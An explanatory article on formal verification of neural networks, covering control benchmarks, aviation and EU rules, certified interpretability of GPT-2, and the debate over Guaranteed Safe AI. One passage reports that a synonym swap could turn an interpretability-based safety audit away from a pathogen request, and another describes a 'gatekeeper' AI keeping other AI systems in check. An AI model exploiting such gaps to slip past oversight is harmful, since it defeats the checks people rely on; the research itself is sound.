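A closed-loop proof can still be little evidence of safety if the property is weak. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car in front brakes suddenly, and the network has to keep a safe distance for five seconds. All four tools proved that it does. But a car that ignored the braking and held its speed would also satisfy the property. In the worst case, its gap starts at 79 metres and shrinks to about 67 after five seconds, while the required distance is 52. The gap would become too short only after about six and a half seconds.

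### A worked example with two aircraft

VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu, tells a pilot to climb or descend. It has nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and gives a new advisory every second. In the benchmark, the pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is descending towards the intruder's altitude. The property requires the two aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds.

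Take a starting descent of 22.5 feet per second, and suppose that the network advises "do not descend" for the first three seconds. The benchmark lets the pilot respond by pulling up at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 32.2 feet per second squared. If the pilot pulls up at a constant acceleration a, the aircraft loses this much height in t seconds:

22.5t − at²/2

Subtracting this from the starting range gives the possible heights above the intruder:

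| Time | Pulling up at 7g/24 | Pulling up at g/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 129 to 133 ft | 129 to 133 ft |
| 1 second | 111.2 to 115.2 ft | 110.5 to 114.5 ft |
| 2 seconds | 102.8 to 106.8 ft | 100.1 to 104.1 ft |
| 3 seconds | 103.8 to 107.8 ft | 97.7 to 101.7 ft |

With the stronger response, the aircraft is climbing again by the third second and has stayed above 100 feet. With the weaker one, the aircraft violates the property from some starting heights. The published results fit this calculation. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the property for a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration. CORA and CROWN-Reach refuted it for a pilot who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together.

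The network's advice is an assumption in the table, but a verifier has to check it. At every step, CROWN-Reach bounds all nine scores over the whole range of states and confirms that the same advice has the best score throughout. If part of the range led to different advice, the tool would have to follow both possibilities.

The benchmark's original property allows the pilot to choose any permitted acceleration at every step. Some tools can't handle so many combinations, so the organisers let them fix the choice in advance. Even a proof for the "worst" pilot therefore does not cover every pilot. The refutation shows a loss of vertical separation, not a collision, because after three seconds the aircraft are still 22 seconds from meeting horizontally.

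### Aviation, ISO and EU rules

Aviation authorities have long experience with formal proofs about ordinary software and have begun to consider them for neural networks. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a joint report on how formal methods could support the approval of machine learning. Its example is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft component, the same application as the Collins benchmark in VNN-COMP. ForMuLA treats proofs as one part of a process that also covers requirements, data, training and testing. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on detailed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation.

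The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, also from 2023, describes how to use formal proofs to assess the robustness of neural networks. A companion report, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, also surveys statistical and empirical tests. ISO/IEC 24029-2 helps an engineer choose and apply a proof method, but it doesn't set a perturbation radius or a certified accuracy that a network must reach. Anyone who cites an assessment under this standard therefore still needs to give the details of what was proved.

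Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and it lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. It doesn't mention formal proofs. A provider could offer a proof as evidence of robustness, but would also have to declare the system's accuracy, which requires a test set. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

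### How far proofs reach for language models

Language models are much harder to verify than the controllers in ARCH-COMP, partly because of their size but more because of their design. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than the image classifier VGG-16, for which α,β-CROWN settled all 18 instances in VNN-COMP. Transformers, the networks behind language models, use attention, which assigns each token (a word or word fragment) a weight for every token it can draw on. To compute these weights, the network multiplies numbers that all depend on the input, so enclosing each number separately gives loose bounds. Huang, Wei and colleagues address this in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* with adjustable linear bounds for the products, much as α-CROWN does for ReLUs.

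Memory also limits verification. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out that the usual programs must hold all the weights and bounds on a single graphics processor. They adapted techniques used to train large models across several processors.

The properties also differ from the ones people usually care about. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied whether parts of GPT-2 small keep attending to the same token when the input changes slightly. They made use of the fact that attention weights always add up to 1. Suppose that separate bounds place three weights in these ranges:

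0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.4

The three weights must add up to 1, and the lowest values in their ranges add up to exactly that. Each weight must therefore equal its lowest value, so the first is the largest by 0.2. The ranges alone would allow the first two weights to both be 0.5.

Earlier researchers had identified heads 0.1 and 0.10, two parts of the model's first layer, as detectors of repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences that contained a repeated name. They certified that head 0.10 kept its main target in all 60 sentences when each number in the embeddings changed by up to 0.0005, but they could certify this for head 0.1 in only one sentence. Observation had missed this difference, since the two heads do similar jobs on ordinary text.

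These regions are tiny, however. By the researchers' calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The region around a sentence therefore contains no other sentence, so the proof does not cover any change of wording.

Results that span several layers are also weaker than strict proofs. To keep the bounds tight, Zhang and colleagues estimated one error term by sampling and multiplied it by a safety factor (2 for GPT-2). They found no counterexample in 450 checks, but this is the same kind of evidence as a failed attack. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, their method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. Attacks and random sampling found no violation in 90.9% of cases, so many remain undecided.

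Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used regions that do contain other sentences. For each word, they took the embeddings of its synonyms and included every point between them. They wanted to check the simplified networks that researchers substitute for parts of a language model to interpret it. These networks have a small number of active features with readable labels. In one example, a request about growing a pathogen activated features about germ cultures. Replacing one word with a synonym activated features about workplace culture instead, and a safety auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

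For each layer of GPT-2, a verifier calculated how far the substitute could differ from the part of the model it replaces. The possible difference was substantial in every layer and grew in the later ones. Attacks also found large differences, so loose bounds can't fully explain the result. Training one substitute with verification in mind reduced the proved limit on the difference by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of that substitute's 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive a change of synonyms.

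GPT-2 itself is part of the problem. Replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's prediction of the next token in 21% of cases. A property that requires the same prediction is false in those cases, so a better verifier could refute it faster but could not prove it.

Ladner and Althoff verified each layer separately because verifiers can't yet handle the whole model. They propose chaining the proofs together. If the proof for one layer shows that its outputs stay within a certain box, and the proof for the next layer covers every input in that box, the two proofs together cover both layers. So far the output boxes don't fit inside the input regions verified for the next layer. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified region was about five times too small.

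Restricting what a model does can make stronger results possible. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) studies a small GPT-2-style transformer that turns the description of a part into a sequence of operations. It represents the model's possible outputs as a network of states with a probability for each step, then calculates a guaranteed range for the probability that a specification holds. This method suits a model with a limited set of operations better than one that can write anything.

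None of these results comes close to proving a property such as "never helps someone break into a computer". That would require a stronger verifier and a mathematical description of all the requests that count as asking for such help. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody has an adequate model of how changes in tokens relate to changes in meaning, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

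### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to prove something about a model's effects on the world instead of describing everything it might say. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

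The VerticalCAS benchmark already has this structure on a small scale. The equations for height and climb rate are its world model, the 100-foot rule is its specification, and CORA is one of its verifiers. The disagreement is about whether anyone can build a world model and a specification for an advanced AI system that acts in the open world.

Critics doubt such proofs mainly because they require an accurate model of the world. A few equations can describe two aircraft approaching each other, but there is no complete set of rules for biology. To prove that a molecule designed by an AI is harmless, one would have to model what it does in a human body. *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and points out that scientists don't know what much of human RNA does. Even perfect rules wouldn't be enough, because a prediction also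 requires accurate data about the starting conditions, and no one can measure a whole body or city in the necessary detail.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that the world model doesn't have to be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will be used. Where the details are uncertain, the model can include more possibilities than can really occur. For example, an engineer who doesn't know exactly how well a car brakes can prove safety for every braking force in a range.

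This reply works when someone knows the limits of what can happen. Braking force, for example, has a reliable minimum, but the unknown effects of a new molecule have no such limit. A cautious model would have to allow for almost any harm, so the verifier could never prove the molecule safe. A less cautious model might leave out the effect that matters. The reply therefore succeeds for machines and other well-understood systems, but largely fails for the biological cases that worry the critics.

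Another answer is to learn the world model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that systems can learn models with a measurable error and then use them for verification. But the error measured on past data may differ from the error in new situations, particularly those created by the AI system's own actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone can't establish that a world model is safe, because mistakes in observation, planning or control can also lead to unsafe decisions.

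Supporters also argue that the slow past adoption of formal methods is poor evidence about their future, because proofs used to take experts years and AI systems are becoming much better at mathematics. The evidence now favours the supporters on this point. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

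Making proofs easier to produce doesn't settle the argument about world models, though. For a program, the hardest part of the world model already exists, because engineers have specified how the processor behaves. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a company that sells verification, write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to choosing the right specification, model and assumptions, which are the parts the critics doubted from the start.

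The largest practical attempt at the approach has also moved towards software. *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), described a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits, for example while they balanced an electricity grid or optimised clinical trials. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Dalrymple, who led the programme, has since become its technical advisor, and the programme now concentrates on tools for mathematical assurance and their use in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes tools that groups of AI agents would use to produce formally verified work quickly and in large amounts.

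ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI and does not say that the original plan failed. Still, the programme has moved to the area the critics objected to least. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on the safety of AI systems themselves. Verified software can make it harder for an AI system, or a person using one, to break into a computer, but verifying that software does not prove how the AI system will behave.
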